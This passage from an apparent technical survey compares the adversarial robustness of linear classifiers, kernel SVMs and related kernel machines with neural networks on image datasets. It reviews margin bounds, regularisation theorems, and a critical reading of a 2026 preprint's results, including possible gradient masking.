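Fawzi and colleagues prove that the gap exists for every linear classifier. They measure robustness to noise as the largest $\ell_2$ norm at which random perturbations change the label no more than a chosen fraction of the time. For a fraction of 1% and $d$ pixel values, this norm is between $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$ times the boundary distance. A normal approximation gives a ratio of $\sqrt{d}/2.33$, or 12 for MNIST, and they measured about the same ratio for a linear SVM on digits.

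An attacker can close most of this gap with little control over the perturbation. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied attackers restricted to combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions in pixel space. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that works is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the boundary distance. With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the best unrestricted one. The same relation holds for curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough, and the researchers found it accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

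Because random changes to pixels mostly cancel out, training with random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested such noise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The network mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial MNIST images after ordinary training, and 86.2% after training on images with a fixed amount randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel.

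### What the SVM margin guarantees

When a hyperplane can separate the training images, the SVM scales $w$ and $b$ so that the nearest images have scores of 1 and −1. By the distance formula, those images are $1/\lVert w \rVert_2$ from the boundary, and all others are at least that far. This margin guarantees that no perturbation with a smaller $\ell_2$ norm can change the SVM's prediction for any training image.

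The guarantee is weaker for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. Since $\lVert w \rVert_1$ can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times $\lVert w \rVert_2$, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary can be as small as the margin divided by 28 on MNIST, or by 55 on CIFAR-10. With the weights of the first example, the $\ell_2$ margin is 0.71, but the $\ell_\infty$ margin is 0.026, or 6.5/255. The guarantee does not cover new images, which may be closer to the boundary than any training image.

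Training can widen the margin in another norm by penalising the matching dual norm of $w$. Penalising $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is designed to make an SVM resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while penalising the largest absolute weight is designed to make it resist sparse attacks, which change a few inputs by a lot. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) reports that an SVM with the largest-weight penalty can far outperform a standard SVM against sparse attacks, and recommends the standard SVM as a compromise when the attacker changes many inputs slightly.

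### Regularisation as a defence, and against whom

If no hyperplane separates the training images, the SVM adds up a loss for each image, $\max(0, 1 - y\,g(x))$, and a penalty on the size of $w$. This penalty, the regulariser, is usually there to stop the classifier from fitting accidents of the training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it is also a defence against a particular adversary. For training images that are not separable, minimising

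$$c \lVert w \rVert_2 + \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

gives the same classifier as minimising the worst-case loss without any penalty:

$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le c} \; \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i (w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big)$$

The proof is short. Moving image $i$ by $\delta_i$ raises its loss by at most $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \lVert w \rVert_2$, so the adversary can raise the total by at most $c \lVert w \rVert_2$. Because the images are not separable, at least one is on the wrong side of the boundary and has a positive loss. Using the whole budget on that image raises the total by exactly $c \lVert w \rVert_2$, which is the penalty in the first problem. The theorem also holds for other norms of $w$, with the perturbations measured in the dual norm.

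The budget $c$ covers the whole training set, whereas an attacker has a separate budget for each image. The common form of the SVM minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ plus $C$ times the summed losses, and comparing derivatives shows that this corresponds to $c = \lVert w \rVert_2 / C$. With $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 1.4$, as in the first example, and $C = 1$, the adversary in the theorem can change the training images by a total of 1.4. Spread over 10,000 images, that is 0.00014 each, while fooling the classifier on the image with a score of 3 takes a change of 2.14. So the theorem is correct, but the robustness it guarantees gives little protection against attacks on individual images.

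Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they were concerned with noise, which rarely pushes every image in its worst direction at once. Allowing a full perturbation for each of $m$ images could require a penalty up to $m$ times as large, which they considered too conservative.

For a linear classifier, the worst case for each image has an exact formula too. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with budget $\epsilon$ turns the loss into

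$$\max\big(0,\, 1 - y\,g(x) + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1\big)$$

Minimising its sum is adversarial training with a perfect attack. The penalty is now inside the loss, so it vanishes for images that are far enough from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a similar objective for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. They noted that an ordinary penalty on $\lVert w \rVert_1$ keeps shrinking the weights even when the margins are good. But if the classifier is too simple to fit the data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

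Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to kernel SVMs, but the adversary then moves images in the kernel's feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, the training images are always separable there, and the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. A distance in feature space still implies a minimum distance in pixel space, because a pixel perturbation $\delta$ moves the image's feature vector by at most $\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\lVert \delta \rVert_2$. An image 0.1 from the boundary in feature space is therefore at least 0.71 away in pixel space when $\gamma = 0.01$. With the narrower kernel $\gamma = 0.5$, this minimum falls to 0.1.

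### The limit set by the class means

No training method can push a linear boundary far from both classes if their average images are close together. Take two classes with equal numbers of images and means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Count an image's distance to the boundary as positive if the classifier labels it correctly and negative otherwise. Averaging over all images gives

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{2} \, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_2} \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{2} \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

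where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the line joining the means. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive this formula and call $\theta$ the tilting angle. At $\theta = 0$, the boundary is parallel to that of a classifier that picks the nearer class mean, and the average distance is as large as it can be. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the distance approaches zero, even if the classifier still separates the classes.

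They then trained 81 linear SVMs for each pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class and penalties from very weak to very strong. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted to fit a few awkward training images, using directions in which the digits vary little. This gave the lowest training error but left the boundary close to the data. A strong penalty brought $w$ back towards the difference between the class means, which moved the boundary further from the data but caused more training errors. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. Some regularisation therefore improves both accuracy and robustness, but beyond that point, more of it increases robustness and reduces accuracy, as with the strongest weight decay in Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers.

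Fawzi and colleagues had earlier found the corresponding limit on the average boundary distance $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, which counts every distance as positive. For two equally common classes and a classifier with $b = 0$,

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le \frac{1}{2} \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_2 + 2MR$$

where $R$ is the error rate and $M$ the largest $\ell_2$ norm of any image. The last term corrects for misclassified images, which may be far from the boundary on the wrong side. A classifier with no errors cannot exceed half the distance between the means.

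For images scaled to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, they compared this limit with the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other class:

| Classes | Half the distance between means | Average distance to nearest image of other class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 and 5 (with small random shifts) | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane and automobile | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The average airplane image and the average automobile image are both blurry, so they are much closer together than two individual photographs typically are. The boundary of an error-free linear classifier would therefore have to lie, on average, within 0.06 of the CIFAR-10 images.

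Errors loosen the bound quickly. With $M = 1$, each percentage point of error adds 0.02, so at 7% error the limit for the digits doubles to 0.28. At 15% error, the correction for the CIFAR-10 pair is 0.30, five times the term for the means, so the bound rules out little. Tanay and Griffin's signed average needs no correction, but it measures accuracy as well as robustness.

### Brightness or orientation

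Fawzi and colleagues use an artificial task to show how a perfectly accurate classifier can still be fragile. Each image contains a single line of pixels with value 1 on a background of 0, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small constant $a$ to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A person would sort the images by orientation, but overall brightness also separates the classes perfectly.

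A linear classifier can separate the classes only by brightness, because the average vertical image and the average horizontal image, taken over all positions of the line, are the same apart from the shift by $a$. The best linear classifier adds up all the pixels, and its boundary distance is $\sqrt{d}\,a$, half the distance between the class means. For 2×2 images with $a = 0.05$, this distance is 0.1, and the attacker only has to change each pixel by 0.05.

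A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels together. Numbering the 2×2 pixels down the columns, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ form the left column, Fawzi and colleagues use a rule that factors into

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

Expanding the brackets gives one positive product for each column, which is large when both of its pixels are bright, and one negative product for each row. The score is therefore positive for a vertical line and negative for a horizontal one. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither bracket, so the score stays the same. The boundary distance is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, for any $a$. The smallest successful perturbation moves half the brightness from one end of the line to the diagonally opposite pixel, which leaves an image halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line.

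Both classifiers make no errors on this task, but one is seven times as robust as the other. Test accuracy does not measure this difference because every test image has both the right orientation and the right brightness. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found theoretical evidence that simple classifiers and data are more likely than not to produce such a mismatch between clean and robust accuracy.

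### Too linear, or not flexible enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behavior is enough to cause adversarial examples, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks might explain them. If a linear model's average absolute weight is $m$ and the image has $n$ pixels, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the model's score by $\epsilon m n$. The change in score grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays the same.

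"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s. The classifier mislabelled 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after a single gradient-sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, people can still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks respond to small perturbations much as a linear model does, because designers choose units that behave almost linearly to make training easier. As evidence, they noted that the same one-step attack works on these networks. They also followed a maxout network's scores along the attack direction and found that the scores were piecewise linear and the labels were wrong over long stretches, not just in small pockets.

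Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels. If both the score and the possible change quadruple, the boundary distance stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, added some noise, and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test images took $\ell_2$ perturbations of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. More pixels widen the gap between adversarial and random perturbations, but they do not by themselves bring the boundary closer.

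They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier is robust. Each image is 100×100 pixels. The left half is noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and average the right half. To change its label, an attacker has to turn the black half at least mid-grey, at which point a person would also be unsure of the class. This is consistent with Fawzi and colleagues' bound, because the class means are very far apart. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

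A network of piecewise-linear units divides pixel space into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the regions between an image and its adversarial version, and reports that gradient-sign perturbations cross many of them, more than random perturbations do. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation, and it does refute the assumption that the network is a single linear function around the image. A weaker version of the explanation could still hold if the slope changes only a little from one region to the next, so that the total change in score stays close to a linear prediction.

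Fawzi and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to classifiers having low flexibility relative to the difficulty of the task. In their account, a linear rule fails on the line images because it cannot represent orientation, while a more flexible family could at least contain a robust solution. Their measurements only partly support this. More flexible SVMs were clearly more robust on digits but hardly more robust on CIFAR-10, and adding a second layer to a small convolutional network improved robustness more than adding a third.

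The two accounts partly agree. Goodfellow and colleagues also hold that linear models lack the capacity to resist attacks, because a linear score cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between classes. They too expected stronger nonlinearity to help, and they tested a shallow RBF network, which responds only near learned reference points. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ it mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial MNIST images, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

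Neither group claims that flexibility is enough to make a classifier robust. Fawzi and colleagues' bounds limit what the best classifier in a family can achieve, but training may produce a much worse one. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can represent robust functions, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. When they tried deep networks with quadratic units, every model nonlinear enough to resist perturbations had a high error on its training set.

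## Kernel support vector machines compared with neural networks

Kernel SVMs have curved boundaries in pixel space, so the limits on linear classifiers do not apply to them. Curved boundaries do not guarantee that they are harder to fool than neural networks, and experiments up to 2021 gave little reason to think they are, at least on photographs. A large preprint from 2026 reports that kernel machines are clearly more robust than networks on most small-image datasets. Parts of that result seem well supported, but its most striking number is hard to explain.

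### Why a wide margin can be narrow in pixels

An SVM maximises its margin in the kernel's feature space, while an attacker changes pixels. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, a short derivation connects the two. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$, so that $k(x, x')$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. Every image has a similarity of 1 with itself, so

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2k(x, x') = 2\left(1 - e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 / 2\sigma^2}\right)$$

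Two feature vectors are therefore never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, no matter how different the images are. With a narrow kernel, almost every pair is about that far apart, so a moderate change in pixels and a huge one produce nearly the same distance in feature space.

A distance in feature space still implies some minimum distance in pixels. Since $1 - e^{-t}$ is at most $t$, the right-hand side above is at most $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 / \sigma^2$, and moving an image by $r$ moves its feature vector by at most $r/\sigma$. The score $f$ is linear in feature space. The length of its weight vector there is the function's norm:

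$$\lVert f \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j y_i y_j \, k(x_i, x_j)$$

The same move therefore changes the score by at most $\lVert f \rVert \, r/\sigma$. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to change the score by $|f(x)|$, so the boundary distance satisfies

$$d_2(x) \ge \frac{\sigma \, |f(x)|}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

(A constant term $b$ counts in $f(x)$ but not in the norm, because it cancels when the score changes.)

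Take an SVM with only two training images, one per class, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 6. By symmetry, its boundary is halfway between them at any kernel width. If the scores of the two images are 1 and −1, the quantities are:

| Width $\sigma$ | Norm of $f$ | Margin in feature space | Guaranteed pixel distance | True pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 1.97 | 3 |
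| 10 | 3.48 | 0.29 | 2.87 | 3 |

The narrowest kernel has the widest margin in feature space but the weakest robustness guarantee in pixel space. Narrowing the kernel lowered the norm of the weight vector here, but not by enough to offset the effect of the smaller kernel width on the guarantee.

With more images, narrowing the kernel can also raise the norm. If 100 similar images share a label, one broad bump with a norm of about 1 can give them all a score near 1, whereas a very narrow kernel needs 100 separate bumps with a combined norm of about 10. If a new image is several widths away from every training image, narrowing also brings its score close to the constant term. Unless that term is large, the guarantee for that image almost disappears, although the true boundary may still be far away. The bound therefore tends to be much too low for narrow kernels, while Han and Rubinstein showed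 that plain gradient attacks can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary.

The same derivation for the Laplacian kernel $e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert_2/\sigma}$ gives a weaker guarantee, $\sigma f(x)^2 / (2\lVert f \rVert^2)$. If $|f(x)|$ is a tenth of $\lVert f \rVert$, the Gaussian guarantee is $0.1\sigma$ and the Laplacian one is $0.005\sigma$. The bounds therefore suggest that Laplacian machines are more fragile than Gaussian ones, but in most of the measurements below they are less fragile.

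### The early measurements

Fawzi and colleagues measured the distance from images to the decision boundary of SVMs on two pairs of classes. One pair was the digits 4 and 5 from MNIST, with 2,000 training images, and the other was airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images. They scaled every image to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. The last row of the table gives the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class.

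| Classifier | Digits, test error | Digits, average boundary distance | Photographs, test error | Photographs, average boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian SVM, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian SVM, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
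| *Distance between classes* | | *0.72* | | *0.39* |

On the digits, the more flexible kernels improved both accuracy and robustness. The narrower Gaussian SVM's boundary distance was four times that of the linear SVM and close to half the distance between the classes. On the photographs, these kernels removed a quarter or more of the errors but barely changed the boundary distance, which for the best SVM was only 15% of the distance between the classes.

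The figure of 0.32 is less certain than the others. Fawzi and colleagues measured the distances on training images, which a narrow kernel fits individually, so new images may lie closer to the boundary. They also note that their search gives only an upper bound on each distance. A typical unscaled MNIST digit has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 9, so $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ corresponds to a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.06 to 0.12 on unscaled pixels, depending on how one defines the width. Han and Rubinstein's plain gradient descent had already begun to fail in that range. Polynomial kernels do not decay with distance as this kernel does, so the cubic SVM's 0.24 is better evidence that a curved boundary helps on digits.

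Average robustness can also hide a difference between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the robustness of Gaussian SVMs to random noise, because these SVMs often assign small pockets of pixel space to one class and everything else to the other. Random noise may easily push an image out of a pocket but almost never push one in.

Fawzi and colleagues' theoretical limits on the robustness of quadratic classifiers, 1.4 on the digits and 0.87 on the photographs, are too high to rule anything out. A classifier without errors cannot have an average boundary distance above 0.72 on the digits or 0.39 on the photographs, because an attacker can always turn an image into the nearest image of the other class. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that better training could make quadratic classifiers more robust, but they base this on the large gap between their limits and the measured distances.

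The radial-basis-function (RBF) network in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is closely related to the Gaussian kernel machine. Its confidence in its wrong labels was so low that rejecting low-confidence answers would catch many of its errors. A linear softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the adversarial MNIST images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that switching to a nonlinear model family such as RBF networks can significantly reduce vulnerability, whereas dropout, pretraining and model averaging do not. But they attacked with a single gradient step, which is least reliable on a model whose response fades with distance from its reference points, and the RBF network still mislabelled more than half the images.

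In his 2021 MIT thesis, Wang compared kernel classifiers with neural networks and found them "non-robust in similar ways". According to Yadav and colleagues, his kernel classifiers were SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels. Wang concluded that anyone who wants a robust classifier has to aim for one explicitly, by choice of model family or by training for robust accuracy.

### A larger comparison

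Yadav and colleagues disagree with Wang about Gaussian kernels, which they found robust "with proper tuning". Their preprint covers Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts), QMNIST (a rebuilt version of MNIST), SVHN and CIFAR-10. KMNIST and QMNIST each have ten classes and the same image format as MNIST. On the three greyscale datasets, they trained ten-class models as well as a two-class model for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

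They used Gaussian and Laplacian kernels with three losses. The SVM's hinge loss is zero once an image is far enough on the right side of the boundary. Kernel ridge regression uses a square loss, which pulls each score towards a fixed target. Kernel logistic regression uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the correct class's score pulls further ahead of the others. The networks were fully connected ones with two to five layers and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s that they modernised with ReLU units and max-pooling. (They also tested a much larger WideResNet, which lost accuracy faster than LeNet at larger budgets.)

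Each family used the settings with the highest clean accuracy on held-out images, so no model was selected for its robustness. The amount of tuning varied from 40 combinations of width and penalty for ridge regression and 56 for the SVMs to 20 combinations of width and learning rate for logistic regression and 108 settings for the fully connected networks. LeNet used standard settings with no search.

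The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD for the ten-class models after ordinary training. Budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, in units of 1/255, and accuracy at a budget of 0 is clean accuracy.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, 0 | 8 | 20 | 32 | KMNIST, 0 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 17.6% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 13.7% |
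| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 12.7% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 33.8% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 29.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, every kernel machine kept far more accuracy than LeNet at a budget of 8/255, and three of them had clean accuracy within one point of LeNet's. At 2/255, LeNet had already fallen to 74.8%, compared with 82.4% for the Gaussian SVM and 86.1% for Laplacian ridge regression. Some gaps were larger on two-class tasks. In distinguishing T-shirts from bags at 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 points more accurate than the fully connected network.

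The ranking is different on KMNIST. LeNet beat all four kernel machines in the table at 8/255, and it beat the Gaussian SVM at every budget up to 40/255. The Laplacian machines beat LeNet only at larger budgets. Similarly, on QMNIST, LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression were nearly equal at 8/255, where they kept 96.4% and 96.5%, but at 20/255 they kept 79.7% and 89.6%. So on characters and digits, kernel machines have an advantage over a convolutional network only when the perturbations are large enough to see.

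Yadav and colleagues also estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary, using a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. For most images on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, the attack needed a larger perturbation against Laplacian ridge regression than against the fully connected network. The median perturbation needed was larger for Gaussian logistic regression than for adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, and nearly twice as large on KMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, this test removes the effect of unequal clean accuracy but not the effect of a weak attack, because it uses the same attack to find each distance.

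### The 73.4% result

The preprint's most striking result is that Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a budget of 40/255 without adversarial training. At the same budget, an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%, a Gaussian SVM 16.2% and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%. The lead over the adversarially trained networks is less impressive than it looks, because Yadav and colleagues trained those networks against a budget of 16/255 but tested them at 40/255.

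The 16.2% for the SVM also conflicts with the preprint's appendix, which gives 3.9% for a Gaussian SVM on the same dataset at the same budget. The main comparison is supposed to report the lower result from two attacks, so the two figures cannot both be for the same SVM. If 3.9% is right, the Gaussian SVM does about as well as an ordinary LeNet, which kept 4.1%.

Gaussian logistic regression stands out among the kernel machines as much as among the networks. Robust accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 was:

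| Kernel | SVM | Ridge regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.9% or 16.2% | 12.5% | 73.4% |
| Laplacian | 11.4% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

Five of the six combinations are at or below about 16%, and the exception is the Gaussian kernel with the logistic loss. Neither the kernel nor the loss alone can fully explain the gap, because the Gaussian kernel did badly with the other two losses, and the logistic loss did no better than the square loss with a Laplacian kernel. Yadav and colleagues do not explain the gap.

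Lower clean accuracy partly explains the robustness gap of about 60 points, but the accuracy differences are far too small to explain all of it. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian logistic regression had a clean accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 89.6% for the Gaussian SVM, and it was also among the least accurate models on the other two greyscale datasets. Sacrificing a few points of clean accuracy can increase robustness, as it did for heavily regularised linear classifiers, but a gap this large must also involve another mechanism.

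One possible mechanism would make the robustness real. Yadav and colleagues tuned logistic regression by its learning rate and not by a penalty, so it may owe its regularisation to training that stops early. Suppose training starts with all scores at zero. Each of the ten classes then has probability 0.1, and after one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the score of class $c$ is

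$$f_c(x) = \eta \left( \sum_{i \in c} k(x, x_i) - 0.1 \sum_{i} k(x, x_i) \right)$$

The second sum is the same for every class, so the model picks the class whose training images have the largest total similarity to $x$. Individual images that are hard to classify have little effect on such a classifier. It resembles the strongly regularised linear SVMs of Tanay and Griffin, which made more errors but kept their boundaries far from the data. Further training fits the hard images and can bring the boundary closer to the data. If the Gaussian model stayed near this starting point at the best learning rate, it would be less accurate and more robust than an SVM trained to convergence.

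Another possible mechanism is gradient masking. Both white-box attacks used the cross-entropy loss, which logistic regression can keep lowering by scaling up all its scores, without changing any label or boundary distance. But once the correct class's score leads by about 110, the other classes' probabilities are too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack stalls. Scaling up the scores does not keep lowering the hinge or square loss, so the same attack would work better on SVMs and ridge regression.

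Neither mechanism obviously exempts the Laplacian kernel. On Fashion-MNIST, Laplacian logistic regression had an unusually flat accuracy curve, with 33.8% at 32/255, 30.6% at 40/255 and 26.0% at 55/255, where the Laplacian SVM had dropped to 0.3%. On KMNIST, Laplacian logistic regression fell to 1.3% at 55/255, like the other kernel machines. An attack on the gap between the two highest scores would test directly for saturated gradients.

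The Gaussian bound cannot prove any image robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 40/255 at the kernel widths that Yadav and colleagues tried for logistic regression. Feature vectors have length 1, so for a score without a constant term, $|f(x)|$ never exceeds the norm of $f$ and the guaranteed distance never exceeds the kernel width $\sigma$. The largest width they tried was 4, but an $\ell_\infty$ change of 40/255 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 4.4.

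### Did the attacks find the boundary?

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the results may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, because the main attacks were developed for neural networks. They think this is unlikely, since kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces on which gradient attacks work well. However, smoothness does not guarantee that these attacks measure robustness accurately. Plain gradient descent overstated the robustness of Han and Rubinstein's narrow-kernel SVMs, even though they were perfectly smooth.

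Their main safeguard was the black-box attack SPSA, which did worse than PGD on every exact kernel machine they tested with it. But they averaged only 16 random vectors per gradient estimate, or 32 for logistic regression. If all 784 entries of the gradient are equally large, the noise in a 16-vector estimate is about seven times the signal. They also compared losses only at points within 0.001 per pixel of the image, which are too close to reach beyond a plateau in the loss. And they used cross-entropy again, so SPSA would stall on saturated scores just as PGD would.

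The results confirm that SPSA was weak. On KMNIST at 40/255, the Laplacian SVM kept 69.2% accuracy under SPSA but only 11.4% under PGD. SPSA did expose severe masking in the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, but an attack this weak would miss a moderate case. For Gaussian logistic regression, the table comparing SPSA with PGD covers Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the model got its 73.4%. The ten-class tests also stopped at 55/255, or 0.22, well below the budget of 0.5 at which any working attack must reduce every model to chance.

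How misleading the attack can be depends on the kernel. In the earlier example with support vectors at distances 5 and 6, the values of a Gaussian kernel of width 1 differed by a factor of about 245. The values of a Laplacian kernel of the same width differ by a factor of only 2.7, so both classes still affect the direction of the attack. The results for exact Laplacian machines are therefore easier to trust than those for narrow Gaussian ones. Yadav and colleagues chose a Gaussian kernel of width 2 for their adversarially trained logistic regression, which gives a factor of about 4. If ordinary logistic regression used the same width, a misleading direction is unlikely to explain its 73.4%, and saturated scores are the more likely form of masking.

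The evidence for a kernel advantage is strongest for Laplacian ridge regression and the Laplacian SVM on Fashion-MNIST. Their clean accuracy matches LeNet's, their accuracy under attack is more than ten points higher at a budget of only 2/255, and their gradients should be informative. Ranzato and Zanella's proofs support a kernel advantage on MNIST at budgets up to 0.03, but only over fully connected networks, because the comparison included no convolutional ones.

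Yadav and colleagues found that narrower Laplacian kernels generally had higher robust accuracy under strong attacks and sometimes lower clean accuracy. For Gaussian kernels, the effect of width varied more between datasets. They also compared kernels from the Matérn family, which runs from the Laplacian to the smoother Gaussian, at a fixed width and penalty. The smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. A stronger penalty improved robustness at larger attack budgets on the three greyscale datasets but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. It gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

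These comparisons, which used ridge regression and PGD, favored rough Laplacian kernels. This is the opposite of what the distance bounds suggest, though that may only mean the bounds are loose. It also makes the results of Gaussian logistic regression, which uses the smoothest kernel in the family, more puzzling.

### When the kernel learns features

An ordinary kernel weighs all pixels equally when it measures the distance between two images. A recursive feature machine learns which directions in pixel space matter. It measures the distance between images $x$ and $z$ as $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}$ and starts with $M$ as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance. After fitting the scores, it replaces $M$ with

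$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i) \, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

and fits the scores again. (With ten classes, the sum includes the gradients of all ten scores.) The new distance is most sensitive in the directions that changed the old scores most.

This can help an attacker, because attacks use the same directions. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$, the guaranteed boundary distance becomes $\sigma |f(x)| / (\sqrt{\lambda} \, \lVert f \rVert)$. If learning raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 without changing $|f(x)| / \lVert f \rVert$, the guaranteed distance shrinks tenfold. Directions with small eigenvalues become harder to exploit, but the attacker does not need them.

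The experiments mostly agree. Yadav and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of Laplacian machines fell as they repeated the learning step. Ridge regression with a fixed kernel was clearly more robust than the feature-learning version on KMNIST and QMNIST, while the two were close on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, they reported a Gaussian kernel before and after feature learning:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Fixed Gaussian kernel | After feature learning |
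|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Learning features raised clean accuracy by 20 points, but this advantage was gone at a perturbation size of 4/255. At 8/255, the fixed kernel kept 55% of its clean accuracy and the learned one 26%. Even so, Yadav and colleagues found the feature-learning Gaussian machine the most robust of their SVHN models overall, ahead of Laplacian ridge regression and the fully connected network, which were about equally robust. All of these models are far from the state of the art on SVHN, where standard networks label almost 98% of clean images correctly.

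The kernel width in this experiment was 0.05, the smallest value in the search. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, two SVHN images that differ by 0.05 in every value are 2.8 apart, or 55 kernel widths, and their kernel value would round to zero on a computer. A machine with such a kernel could hardly label 62.6% of new images correctly, so the images probably entered the kernel on some other scale. If so, it matters a great deal whether the budgets refer to the original pixels or to that scale.

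### Photographs again

The CIFAR-10 experiments are much smaller. Yadav and colleagues trained two-class models on five pairs: airplane and frog, airplane and horse, automobile and cat, deer and truck, and dog and ship. They describe the pairs as randomly chosen, but each consists of an animal and a vehicle, so none is as hard to tell apart as cat and dog. They did not train a ten-class kernel machine on CIFAR-10.

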